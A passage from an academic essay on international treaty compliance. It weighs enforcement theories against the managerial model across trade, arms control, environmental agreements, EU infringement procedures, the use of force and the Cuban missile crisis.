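Cheating is punished by a return to the old tariffs, so the cheat loses the benefit B in each period of punishment. At the discount factor of 0.95 that Downs and colleagues use, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent, the loss from two periods of punishment is about 1.85 times B in today's terms. The loss from endless punishment is only 19 times B, because losses far in the future count for almost nothing today. Even the heaviest penalty is therefore limited, while the temptation to cheat keeps growing with the square of the tariff cut.

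In one worked example, sustaining a 5 per cent cut in tariffs requires a threat of two periods of punishment. Even a threat of endless punishment sustains a cut of at most 37.19 per cent, leaving both countries charging about 63 per cent. Both might prefer a deeper cut, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

The figure of 37.19 depends on the payoffs chosen and on how patient the countries are, so it is not an estimate for any real pair of countries. With a discount factor of 0.8, which might describe a leader worried about the next election, endless punishment would be worth only four times B and the deepest workable treaty would be shallower. The limit would rise if countries could impose penalties besides restoring their tariffs. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) lists several, such as withholding a promised loan, stopping talks on an unrelated subject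 or shutting a state out of other joint projects.

Counting any unwelcome reaction as enforcement makes the theory more realistic but also harder to refute, because a critic of the managerial model can then find enforcement behind almost every treaty that works. Even the embarrassment that the Chayeses rely on could count. The theory is distinctive only in predicting that deeper treaties will need more enforcement.

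### Arms control, ozone and trade

If penalties hardly mattered, many treaties should require a lot and carry weak penalties. Downs and colleagues looked for such treaties first among American arms agreements since 1945. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of launchers for land-based long-range missiles at about the existing level. The United States was building no more at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those already under construction. Both countries could add missiles on submarines. SALT II, the successor agreement signed in 1979, required real cuts in launchers but left room for 40 per cent more land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 1985. The total number of nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles permitted on bombers, could grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

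Later arms agreements were much deeper. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole class of weapons, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe cut armies sharply. START reduced strategic delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40 per cent. None of these treaties provided for penalties. Downs and colleagues concede that deep agreements with little enforcement clearly exist. But they doubt that these treaties are good examples, because their depth is measured against the arms production of a Soviet system that had since disappeared. They add that nobody would measure how much NATO achieves by comparing today's Germany with wartime Germany.

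That objection is only partly convincing. Governments signed all three treaties before the Soviet Union dissolved, the missile treaty four years earlier. The most likely explanation is that Gorbachev wanted fewer weapons. In that case, the treaties recorded a change in Soviet interests, and neither fear of penalties nor patient management was the main reason for compliance.

The Montreal Protocol is the managerial school's favourite success, but Downs and colleagues argue that it was shallow too. They cite the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that it codified cuts in CFCs that polluters were already prepared to make. Most of the cuts came before ratification. A defender of the protocol could reply that the treaty caused some of these early cuts, because companies that expect a binding limit may start cutting while it is still being negotiated. The critics are also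 describing the first version of the protocol, before the parties agreed to phase out CFCs altogether.

Penalties began to matter, however, as the ozone rules became stricter. Discussion and aid resolved most breaches, but not the most persistent ones. Russia stopped neglecting its obligations only after institutions associated with the protocol threatened penalties, as Tallberg (2002) recounts in *Paths to Compliance*.

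Trade provides a better test because governments deepened the same set of rules over several decades. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could block a panel's ruling, and the members authorised sanctions only once in the agreement's history. The Uruguay Round, which created the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, removed many of the worst trade barriers. It also made rulings take effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. Retaliation became automatic if the loser neither withdrew the offending measure nor provided compensation. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without stronger protection against cheating. The timing fits their theory well, but the fact that governments adopted both changes together does not show that either required the other.

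The new penalties had limits. Tallberg notes that a WTO member can in practice accept retaliation and continue the breach. The European Union did so over its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle. By April 2000, states were refusing to comply with four of the thirty-two final decisions. Stronger enforcement also depended on the continued consent of the largest members. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, and a losing government could then stall a ruling by appealing.

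Leaders may also keep penalties low on purpose. Downs and colleagues suggest that a politician who signs a trade treaty knows that an important industry may one day demand protection, perhaps during a recession. The politician therefore wants penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to allow a breach when pressure at home is intense, and technical assistance would not change that preference.

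### Breaches with a motive

Breaches should be a less biased sample than treaties, because even if states conclude few agreements that tempt them to cheat, those few should produce most of the violations. Downs and colleagues therefore ask whether well-known breaches came from ambiguity, incapacity or social and economic changes that governments could not control. They begin with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They say arms control scholars agree that it was the most ambitious arms control agreement ever drawn up and had the most compliance problems.

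The treaty limited the size of warships. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's *Gorizia* were each about 20 per cent heavier than their governments announced. The United States could convert two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the finished ships were closer to 36,000. Downs and colleagues admit that the treaty was ambiguous in places. It did not define "naval base" or "fortification", which mattered on the Pacific islands where Japan had promised to build neither. But a navy that builds an oversized cruiser and announces a false weight has understood the limit and has plenty of technical capacity.

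The cruisers are enough to make the point, but two other examples from Downs and colleagues are weaker. The treaty allowed up to 3,000 tons of extra protection against air and submarine attack on existing capital ships, and the United States relied on that clause for its carriers. The managerial model covers this kind of self-serving reading of an unclear text. Downs and colleagues also cite the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was 95 per cent heavier than announced. But Japan began building it in 1937, after the naval treaties had expired, so its size did not breach them.

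Many breaches of GATT also had a clear motive. European subsidies to oilseed producers, American quotas on sugar and Japanese limits on imported beef and citrus fruit all protected domestic producers with political influence. Few governments claimed to have misunderstood what their trading partners expected. In fisheries managed by eleven international commissions, rich states were often the main offenders, although they could have afforded to monitor their fleets. They saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while others ignored the rules.

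Downs and colleagues also reinterpret the tanker rules, in which the managerial school takes particular pride. Separate ballast tanks made breaches easy to see, but port authorities could also refuse entry to a ship without the right certificate or detain it. One day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Port authorities rarely had to impose this penalty because inspectors could catch offenders easily. The case supports the Chayeses' emphasis on transparency but weakens the claim that penalties were marginal.

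The American strategist Fred Iklé had argued in a 1961 article, "After Detection: What?", that detecting a violation does not deter anyone unless the violator has reason to fear what happens next. Under the naval treaties, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics prevented an effective response to those it knew of or suspected. The managerial answer is that discovery often removes the benefit of cheating by itself, since a rival who learns about an oversized cruiser can build a bigger one. This only works if the rival is willing to spend the money.

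The critics sometimes test a different claim from the one the Chayeses made. Downs and colleagues list "uncontrollable social or economic changes" among the managerial causes of breach, but the Chayeses wrote about time lag. The parties can foresee a time lag when they sign, but not a sudden recession or a jump in fuel prices. The absence of such a shock is therefore not evidence of whether the parties had enough time.

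Downs and colleagues think that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation and compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. This large concession limits their own theory too. They recommend enforcement because policymakers know how to use it but have little idea how to change another country's preferences.

### Tests of selection and capacity

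In his 1998 article, Downs compared the depth of a set of multilateral environmental agreements with the extent of their enforcement provisions and found a correlation of 0.74. This is hard to reconcile with the view that formal penalties are almost irrelevant, since governments tended to write more enforcement into the agreements that required the most of them. The correlation does not show that penalties caused compliance, because governments that care most about a problem may want both strict rules and strict enforcement.

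Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, warns that selection into membership is a problem for almost all studies of how treaties influence states, and that the statistical remedies are highly imperfect. Her own research on the International Monetary Fund (IMF) started one of the main disputes. Under Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement, members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Simmons found that states that accepted this obligation were less likely to impose restrictions. In 2005 Jana von Stein argued that those states already differed from the rest in ways the data did not record, and that the commitment itself had little effect once a model accounted for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins responded by matching states that had accepted the obligation with similar ones that had not, and again found a substantial effect. A treaty can both attract states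 that would behave well anyway and make them behave better, but the two results show that the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

There is also some direct evidence for the sense of obligation that the Chayeses rely on. Simmons describes survey experiments by Michael Tomz in which people were much more likely to oppose a policy after learning that it violated international law. She cautions that such opinions do not translate easily into pressure on governments.

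The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 allows a more direct test of the managerial causes of breach. It limited each European party's emissions of four air pollutants, with ceilings to be met by 2010. In *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?*, Kokkvoll Tveit (2018) studied Norway, a rich country with a good environmental reputation that fell far short of its target for nitrogen oxides. He found little evidence for the managerial explanations. Norwegian officials knew the target, had early warnings that the country would miss it, and knew of affordable ways to meet it. But successive governments prioritized oil and gas production.

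The protocol's parties show a similar pattern. They did not disagree about what the text required, and eleven years was enough time to comply. Unexpected economic developments explain only a small part of the shortfall. States with greater administrative capacity did no better than others.

A wider comparison of 176 national targets under this and four earlier European air pollution protocols shows that more capable states did worse on average, even after adjusting for how ambitious each target was. Higher government effectiveness, by about the gap between Finland and Portugal, was associated with a result about 11 percentage points further from the target. One possible reason is that a capable state is also good at pursuing goals that conflict with the treaty, as Norway was at finding and extracting oil.

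These results are strong evidence against incapacity as a general explanation of non-compliance. They are weaker evidence against the Chayeses' own best example, the missing ozone reports from developing countries, because nearly all the states in the European data have at least a moderately competent administration. Norway does not fit the enforcement model well either. Kokkvoll Tveit notes that it introduced a tax on nitrogen oxides in 2007, too late for the deadline, and that the protocol contained no penalty to force it to do so.

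Practitioners tend to give explanations closer to the managerial model. In interviews for *What Factors are Associated with Multilateral Environmental Agreement Noncompliance*, a research project at Virginia Tech, they mostly blamed poor consultation between ministries early on, particularly during negotiations. The Chayeses would have expected this, since they thought careful clearance between departments produced treaties a state could keep. Officials may find it easier to blame poor coordination than their governments' intentions.

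### Combining both approaches in the European Union

The European Union (EU) has unusually good records of breaches and uses both kinds of remedy. It pays for regional development and environmental projects, gives new members extra time, trains officials and publishes guidance on unclear rules. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, suspects a breach, it first talks to the government informally. If that fails, it sends a formal notice, then a reasoned legal opinion, and finally takes the case to the European Court of Justice. A government that ignores the court's judgment may face daily fines.

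Tallberg followed cases through these stages in twelve countries. Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission sent those countries 15,577 formal notices. Only 38 per cent of those cases reached the reasoned opinion, and 11 per cent reached the court. In 1999 the Commission closed 1,900 cases, including suspected breaches that had not yet led to a formal notice, and 1,791 of them ended before referral to the court. Most breaches were therefore temporary, and officials settled them by negotiation, much as the managerial model would predict.

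But these negotiations took place under a threat. The court decided about 90 per cent of its infringement cases in the Commission's favour. Before 1993 it could not fine a government that disregarded a judgment, and the number of disregarded judgments kept growing. From 1997 to 2000 the Commission proposed fines of €6,000 to €264,000 a day in 21 cases. The court imposed only one, on Greece over a waste dump in Crete. In another case France finally complied with a judgment that was eleven years old. The threat of fines mattered because governments usually gave way before they had to pay.

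Tallberg also found both kinds of cause behind the breaches. As the depth argument predicts, Germany had no trouble with EU air pollution rules modelled on its own, while Spain refused to carry them out because they conflicted with its existing system and would have been expensive. Finland's problem was constitutional, because the self-governing Åland Islands had to pass some of the laws themselves. Once the government found a way to deal with this, proceedings against Finland fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999. Shortages of trained staff explain less. Britain had such shortages and still complied fairly well, while France mostly had none and had one of the worst records.

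The EU's programme to create a single market, mainly in the late 1980s and early 1990s, fits both theories. It required nearly 300 legal acts, many of them unwelcome to protected industries, and infringement proceedings doubled in the first half of the 1990s. Downs and colleagues would expect more cheating as the rules became deeper. But national parliaments also had to pass many laws in a short time, and governments cleared much of the backlog after the flow of new rules slowed. That is good evidence for time lag, although the Commission was also taking slow governments to court.

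Researchers who look beyond the EU have reached similar conclusions. The Loop's *Not just carrots and sticks* describes a study that compares major environmental cases before strong courts with those before cooperative treaty committees. The study found that several approaches could get states to carry out their obligations, but each worked only under particular conditions. Tallberg argues that trade and environmental agreements work best with both assistance and penalties.

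The EU's version would be hard to copy. The Commission can start a case without asking any member state, and citizens and companies can sue their own governments in national courts. In most other treaties a state has to bring the complaint itself, and it often hesitates for fear of retaliation or diplomatic trouble. GATT members brought fewer than five cases a year and WTO members about thirty, while the Commission averaged more than 800 a year over the two decades to 2000. Tallberg doubts that most governments want such a system for most treaties, because they would lose too much control.

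## Can ambiguity, incapacity or delay explain a decision to use force?

Ambiguity, incapacity and time lag explain missed targets and late reports fairly well. A government that misses a pollution target, for example, has usually failed to do something. Each explains a planned attack less well, because bombing another country is an action that a government takes, normally on a date its leaders chose.

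### Ambiguity about self-defence

Much of the ban on force is clear. Governments do not argue at the UN that they may conquer a neighbour simply because they want its land. The serious doubt is about self-defence. Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", but the Charter does not define an armed attack.

Lawyers disagree about how much violence gives a state the right to use force in self-defence. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force do, and that giving weapons to rebels in another country does not. The United States has long maintained that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. A government that loses two soldiers in a border skirmish may therefore have a right to strike back under the American view but not under the court's.

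They also disagree about timing. Some read "occurs" literally, so that the attack must have begun. Others point out that Article 51 calls the right "inherent", and conclude that it preserved an older customary right to prevent an imminent attack. They usually cite an 1837 raid in which British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later demanded that Britain show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

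Even lawyers who accept Webster's test dispute what makes an attack imminent. Some consider only how soon it would come, while others would let a government also consider how severe it would be and whether there will be another chance to stop it. In its 2002 national security strategy, the Bush administration argued for adapting the concept of imminence to enemies who could hide their weapons and strike without warning. But a government can describe almost any hostile weapons programme as one it must stop now or never, which leaves little distinction between a pre-emptive strike and a preventive one. In 2004, a panel advising the UN Secretary-General accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack, but said that a state worried about a more distant danger should take its evidence to the Security Council.

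The law is therefore ambiguous in places, but ambiguity causes an attack only if the government was unsure what the rule allowed and a clear answer could have changed its decision. Outsiders can seldom observe this directly, but they can sometimes find out whether the lawyers gave their view before or after the leaders decided. They can also ask whether the government would accept the same reading from an enemy, which is how Chayes and Chayes judged the secret American rules on missile-defence tests. A government in honest doubt should keep to one reading while the facts stay the same, and at least pause once somebody settles the point.

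On this basis, Iraq's justification for invading Kuwait in 1990 looks like a pretext. Iraqi officials first said that a new revolutionary government in Kuwait had invited their troops in, but Iraq annexed the country within a week. Germany offered no such pretext when it invaded Belgium in 1914. Its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted in parliament that the invasion broke international law and pleaded necessity. Chayes and Chayes recall his remark to the British ambassador that the treaty protecting Belgian neutrality was a scrap of paper. They are right that the outrage that followed is evidence that people take treaties seriously, but the German government knew what the treaty said and invaded anyway.

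Since 1945, governments that use force have nearly always claimed a legal basis, usually self-defence. Hughes (2019), in *Beyond the Habitual*, describes how states stress the rules they are keeping, play down others, and use the resulting argument to pursue military and diplomatic aims. A state can sincerely believe an argument that serves its aims, so this does not prove bad faith. But it means that a plausible legal claim made after an attack is poor evidence that the attack resulted from doubt about the law.

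A dispute in the Black Sea is a better example of ambiguity. The United States held that its warships could pass peacefully through another state's coastal waters without permission, while the Soviet Union allowed this only on certain routes. In February 1988 two American warships entered Soviet waters to assert the right, and two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped them. The next year the governments issued a joint statement that ships of all kinds had the right, with conditions, and that they would settle differences through diplomatic channels. Both crews had acted on purpose, but their governments did read the law differently, and clarifying it ended such disputes between them. It helped that both governments wanted only to make their point. Chayes and Chayes mention a similar American operation in 1986 in the Gulf of Sidra, which Libya claimed as its own waters. Libya fired anti-aircraft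 missiles, and American aircraft sank two Libyan patrol vessels.

### Capacity and time lag

Chayes and Chayes remark that even the poorest state can refrain from atmospheric nuclear tests. The same applies to attacking another country, because a government needs no inspectors, subsidies or new legislation to refrain from an attack.

Greater capacity may even make a state more likely to break the rule against using force. To bomb a reactor a thousand kilometres away, a state needs good intelligence, trained crews and probably aerial refuelling, so the states most able to break the rule are among the most capable. Weakness can still give a state a motive to strike first. In 1967 Israel relied on reservists whom it could not keep away from their jobs for long, which made waiting expensive. A security guarantee or other outside help might reduce that kind of motive. But Israel could have refrained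 from attacking, so the pressure it was under bears on whether the attack was justified, not on whether Israel was able to comply.

Time lag explains a decision to use force even less well. A state at peace needs no transition period to comply with a ban on attacking, because it only has to refrain from attacking. Delay becomes relevant only after a breach. When Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council demanded that it withdraw immediately, although moving an army out takes days or weeks. An Iraqi government that had begun to withdraw could reasonably have asked for that time.

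Chayes and Chayes extend the time lag over generations for human rights treaties. A lag of that length may also describe how attitudes to war have changed, but it does not explain why a particular government attacked on a particular night. No government defends an attack before the Security Council by saying that it needs more time to learn to comply.

The Charter also lacks the flexibility that helps states live with regulatory treaties when circumstances change. American-Soviet arms agreements let a party withdraw at short notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, and leaving would not free a state from the ban on force, because customary law contains the same ban. A government that thinks the ban has become too dangerous to keep can still lawfully use force only with Security Council authorisation or in self-defence. Governments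 argue about what Article 51 means because they cannot renegotiate it, which probably explains part of the push to broaden the meaning of "imminent".

### Accidents, misread manoeuvres and armed groups

The managerial causes fit uses of force that no government decided on. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Better communication and identification might have prevented this. Fear of punishment would not have stopped the crew, because they believed they were defending their ship.

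The superpowers wrote several agreements for such cases. According to the CIA's *Soviet-U.S. Bilateral Agreements*, they promised in 1971 to improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons and to notify each other at once of any unexplained incident that risked nuclear war. They also agreed to give notice of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. A 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities covered troops or aircraft that strayed over a border. Raynova (2016) sets out its terms in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. The intruders had to try to stay in contact, take account of instructions, and either leave or go to a place the other side named. There, the host would look after them, help repair their equipment and let them contact their own attaché or consul. These procedures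 applied even if the host did not yet know why they had come.

A state may lack the capacity to control armed groups on its territory. International law requires it not to let them attack other states from there, and unlike the ban on attacking, this duty takes police, soldiers and money. In the 1970s the Lebanese government could not control the Palestinian fighters who attacked Israel from southern Lebanon. After Israel invaded in 1978, the Security Council sent peacekeepers, partly to help the government restore its authority in the south. Such help is the managerial model's remedy for incapacity, but it was not enough. The fighters stayed, and Israel invaded again in 1982.

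Under the Montreal Protocol, countries that could not count their CFCs received help from experts. A state that cannot control its territory may receive such help too, but its incapacity can also become another state's argument for using military force against it. In 2014, the United States told the UN that it could strike the Islamic State group in Syria because the Syrian government was unable or unwilling to stop the group's attacks on Iraq.

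### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The best evidence that management can prevent unwanted fighting comes from the American and Soviet navies. In the 1960s their crews regularly flew low over each other's ships, bumped them and staged mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes over the carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew. Soviet warships also collided with the destroyer *Walker* while it was trying to keep them from disrupting flights from another carrier (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). Any of these encounters could have led a frightened captain to open fire.

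The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. After talks in Moscow and Washington, Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement at the Moscow summit of May 1972. The Federation of American Scientists describes its purpose as reducing the risk of conflict caused by accident, miscalculation or failed communication. It did not limit the size or weapons of either fleet.

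Under the rules, ships operating close together had to stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision, and could not hinder the other side's formations or get in the way of ships launching aircraft. Spying ships had to keep their distance. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, launch objects towards its ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots had to approach with caution and could not perform aerobatics overhead or drop dangerous objects nearby. Ships had to signal their intentions, and each side normally gave three to five days' notice of any activity at sea that might endanger ships or aircraft.

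The agreement did not specify how far apart ships must stay, though a joint committee was to study whether fixed distances would work. This left room for disagreement, which the two navies could discuss through channels the agreement set up. Each navy reported collisions and other incidents through the other's naval attaché in its capital, and the two met every year to review how the rules were working. The first review led to a 1973 protocol that also banned mock attacks on non-military ships. In the first year, the navies worked out special signals so that captains could tell each other what they meant to do.

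Pedrozo reports that within two years the number of incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty. During the 1973 Middle East war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them. Some of the improvement may have come from détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers, which was then at its height. The record of the early 1980s is stronger evidence, because relations were much worse by then. John Lehman, the Navy Secretary, was expanding the American fleet to fight the Soviet one, yet he said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the yearly review, "those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

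The reviews worked partly because they were private. The US Navy even had a stamp for documents meant only for Americans and Soviets. In one meeting in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a Soviet pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. An American diplomat who took part called this unheard of in arms control talks. Jawboning often relies on publicity to embarrass the offender, and the admiral might have denied the violation if the talks had been public.

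In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the Incidents at Sea Agreement eight times around the *Harlan County*, a landing ship observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan a few months earlier, and senior American officers considered postponing the agreement's yearly review. Winkler recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) that a Pentagon legal adviser argued against this, because a postponement might let the Soviets claim that the United States had breached the agreement, and because the review was the place to seek redress. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the city. Their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

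The yearly review could deal with dangerous flying over a landing ship, because the Soviet leadership was willing to have its admirals discuss it. It could not deal with the leadership's deliberate decision to send an army across a border. Similarly, the agreement was still in force between the United States and Russia in late 2023, nearly two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

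Zhang takes a more sceptical view in *Beyond Competition*, based on American records of the negotiations. Zhang argues that both governments wanted to reduce incidents mainly in ways that suited their other military aims, and that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". That may well be true, but the agreement still served its purpose if the new form was less likely to start a war by mistake.

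Much of the earlier harassment was deliberate, so the rules could not have worked only by clearing up misunderstandings. They also restrained commanders who enjoyed taking risks, which suited both governments, since neither wanted a war over a collision. A reckless pilot also endangered his own crew, as the crash near the *Essex* showed, and either navy could harass the other in return the next day. The problem was therefore closer to a coordination problem, such as sharing radio frequencies, than to a prisoner's dilemma, and neither side needed heavy penalties to comply.

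### Similar rules between the United States and China

The United States and China have tried much the same rules with less success. They set up yearly consultations on safety at sea in 1998, and in 2014 their defence ministers signed rules of behaviour that repeated the ban on simulated attacks. Chinese ships and aircraft continued to confront American ones. In 2023 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the nominee to lead American forces in the region, said of the Chinese crews, "I believe they've been directed to be more aggressive". If he is right, the consultations cannot correct this behaviour, because the crews are following orders rather than making mistakes.

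Paparo represented one side of the quarrel, and there are other explanations. China claims more control over the seas within 200 miles of its coast than the United States accepts, so the two governments disagree about where foreign ships may freely operate. Each side now tends to publish the other's misconduct at once, which makes an admission like the Soviet admiral's much harder. Pedrozo adds that most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese civilian agencies, which an agreement between navies would not cover. In March 2009, for example, two cargo ships tried to snag a cable towed by the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, then stopped in front of the ship. Pedrozo says that Chinese government vessels directed them. The comparison supports the view that rules of this kind depend on both governments wanting their crews to keep them, though it does not rule out other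 causes.

### An illustration of a strike as a calculation

For an attack that leaders do decide on, the enforcement model has a simple account. The inequality for cheating on a treaty applies again, with G now the gain from a strike and C the cost that the reaction of others imposes in each of T periods. The state refrains if

G ≤ C × (d + d² + … + dᵀ)

This hypothetical illustration assumes that a state has a discount factor of 0.95 and that the reaction to its strike causes it a loss of 1 per period, starting in the period after the strike. The total loss, discounted to the time of the strike, is about 7.6 if the reaction lasts ten periods and 19 if it never ends. If the state would gain 10 from the strike, it would go ahead if it expected a ten-period reaction and refrain only if it expected the reaction to last at least fifteen periods.

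Suppose the reaction comes from the victim alone, and the strike destroys half of the victim's power to respond. The attacker's loss falls to 0.5 per period, which is worth only 9.5 in total even if the reaction never ends, so the same gain of 10 now makes the strike worthwhile. Cheating on a tariff treaty does not reduce the partner's ability to raise tariffs in return, whereas an attacker can target the forces that would punish it. The penalty therefore has to be large enough to deter a strike even after the strike has reduced it.

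Other states may impose losses on the attacker when the victim no longer can. In this example, an extra loss of only 0.03 per period, continued indefinitely, would make the strike unprofitable again. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, criticises scholars who count a lawbreaker's loss of reputation only as exclusion from future treaties. Blandford argues that states signalled restraint after 1945 by binding themselves to security institutions, so others may see a state that breaks the rules as a threat to their own security. They might then arm themselves or form alliances against it. Whether they do so depends heavily on who the attacker is, and a leader who expects to be out of office in two years may not care much about their response.

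Transparency can make secret cheating pointless, but a reactor destroyed in an air raid stays destroyed even though the raid becomes public within minutes. Discovery helps the victim only if it comes before the attack, while there is time to move aircraft or call in allies.

### Wrong about force, or silent on it?

Chayes and Chayes accept that some breaches are deliberate. They expect jawboning to isolate "the few cases of egregious and willful violation", and they exempt egregious cases from their advice against coercion, but they do not say what makes a case egregious.

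The best argument that the managerial model does not cover force starts from the model's limited scope. Chayes and Chayes wrote about regulatory treaties and what usually goes wrong with them. A planned invasion is an unusual breach, and it breaches a different sort of treaty. Likewise, a bank robbery does not refute an explanation of why most taxpayers file late. If the person who gave that explanation has also said that robbers should go to prison, critics can hardly accuse that person of being soft on robbers.

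The case for calling the managerial model wrong is that Chayes and Chayes include force in their own article. They list security first among the fields it covers. They discuss the Cuban missile crisis under ambiguity, and treat the disarmament that the Security Council imposed on Iraq after the Gulf War as an extreme case of strictness about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also say the Krasnoyarsk radar was widely regarded as an egregious breach, then present it as an example of jawboning. A supporter of the model cannot count egregious breaches when persuasion seems to work and exclude them when it fails. The rarity of such breaches is also a weak defence, because one war can do more damage than thousands of late reports. Downs and colleagues would add that a theory of compliance should be tested on the few treaties that really tempt states to cheat.

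Both arguments are partly right, because the model contains a diagnosis and a remedy. The diagnosis is wrong if extended to a planned attack, since legal doubt seldom decides the matter, any state can refrain, and no state needs time to begin refraining. Chayes and Chayes say little about the remedy in such cases. They give up their objection to coercion in the worst cases but do not say who should apply it, or how, when the offender is strong or has already crippled its victim. Their separate claim that having to give reasons can change what a government does does not require the breach to be innocent, and the missile crisis is their main evidence that it holds even when leaders are considering war.

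## Does legal advice change what leaders decide in a crisis?

Abram Chayes was the State Department's Legal Adviser in October 1962, when the Kennedy administration had to decide whether to bomb Soviet missile sites in Cuba. An American spy plane had photographed the sites under construction on 14 October. President Kennedy learned of them on the 16th and gathered a small group of advisers, which became known as ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council). They argued in secret until he announced his decision in a broadcast on the 22nd.

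ExComm soon narrowed the choice to two options. The United States could bomb the missile sites without warning and perhaps invade afterwards, or it could blockade Cuba to keep out further weapons while demanding that the Soviet Union remove the missiles already there. Kennedy leaned towards bombing at first. On the first day he said, "We're gonna take out these missiles" (quoted in *In the Court of World Opinion*, Benjamin Appel's 2012 dissertation on law and international crises). By the 20th he had chosen the blockade.

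### What the lawyers advised

Government lawyers had started work in August, when Soviet shipments to Cuba were growing but nobody had yet found missiles. In *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*, Walt Rostow (1962) told the White House that a clear legal basis might be crucial. He thought that without one, Americans would hesitate to use the necessary force because of "our own inhibitions".

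The most permissive advice came from Norbert Schlei of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Authority Under International Law to Take Action If the Soviet Union...* (1962). Schlei concluded that the United States could use force against Soviet missile bases in Cuba, but no more than necessary, and that if there was time it should first go to the international security organisations it belonged to. He accepted that self-defence did not ordinarily cover an attack on missile bases unless their use was imminent, but he added an argument from the Monroe Doctrine, the American warning of 1823 that European powers should keep out of the Americas. Kennedy did not want to hear this argument, and snapped "What the hell is that?" when Schlei put the doctrine into a draft statement.

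Other lawyers were stricter. Benjamin Forman of the Defense Department wrote in September that a blockade would be lawful only after an armed attack, a Security Council decision or a decision by the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body for the Americas. Chayes doubted that OAS backing would be enough. According to *Towards 'world support' and 'the ultimate judgment of history'* (Colman, 2019), he advised that month that a blockade with OAS backing could count as enforcement action under the UN Charter, which would require approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

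On 19 October the advisers discussed the law at length. Leonard Meeker, Chayes's deputy, kept the notes that Teaching American History reproduces as *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked about the legal position and was about to call on Meeker when Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, signalled that his own deputy, Nicholas Katzenbach, should speak instead. Katzenbach said that self-defence would justify American action.

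Meeker then said that the missiles were not an armed attack on any country, so Article 51 did not apply. The Security Council would not authorise force either. But the Rio Treaty of 1947, a defence pact among the American republics, allowed its members, by a two-thirds vote, to recommend measures, including armed force, against a situation that endangered the peace of the Americas. Edwin Martin, the official responsible for Latin America, expected fourteen votes immediately, which would be enough, and several more within a day.

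Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who wanted an air strike, agreed with Katzenbach and refused to accept that the United States needed OAS approval. Robert Kennedy said there was ample legal basis for a blockade. Meeker said this was true if the American republics voted for it. Kennedy replied, "That's all political; it's not legal."

An unsigned memorandum of the same date, possibly by Meeker, survives as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal and Practical Consequences of a Blockade of Cuba* (1962). It called self-defence "a difficult argument" without an armed attack. It said the United States could more easily argue that it was acting in an emergency on behalf of the OAS and would promptly seek its ratification, but that this argument would be hard to maintain for an assault on Cuba. The United States could lift a blockade if the OAS refused to ratify it, but could not reverse an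 assault. The legal advice therefore favoured a blockade over an assault, and Kennedy, or at least his advisers, had it before he decided.

### Chayes's account of the decision

In *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1974), Chayes described law as constraining action during the crisis, helping to justify it, and providing institutions and procedures. He did not claim that lawyers had determined the decision.

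Chayes concluded that Article 2(4) was "a significant factor" in the decision against an air strike or invasion. But the advisers talked more about morality than about the Charter. Robert Kennedy compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor and said that thousands of Cubans would die without warning. Chayes replied that men so familiar with the law could hardly have missed the legal side of this moral argument. They probably had not missed it, but people can object to a surprise attack without relying on Article 2(4), as many Americans did after Pearl Harbor, before the Charter existed.

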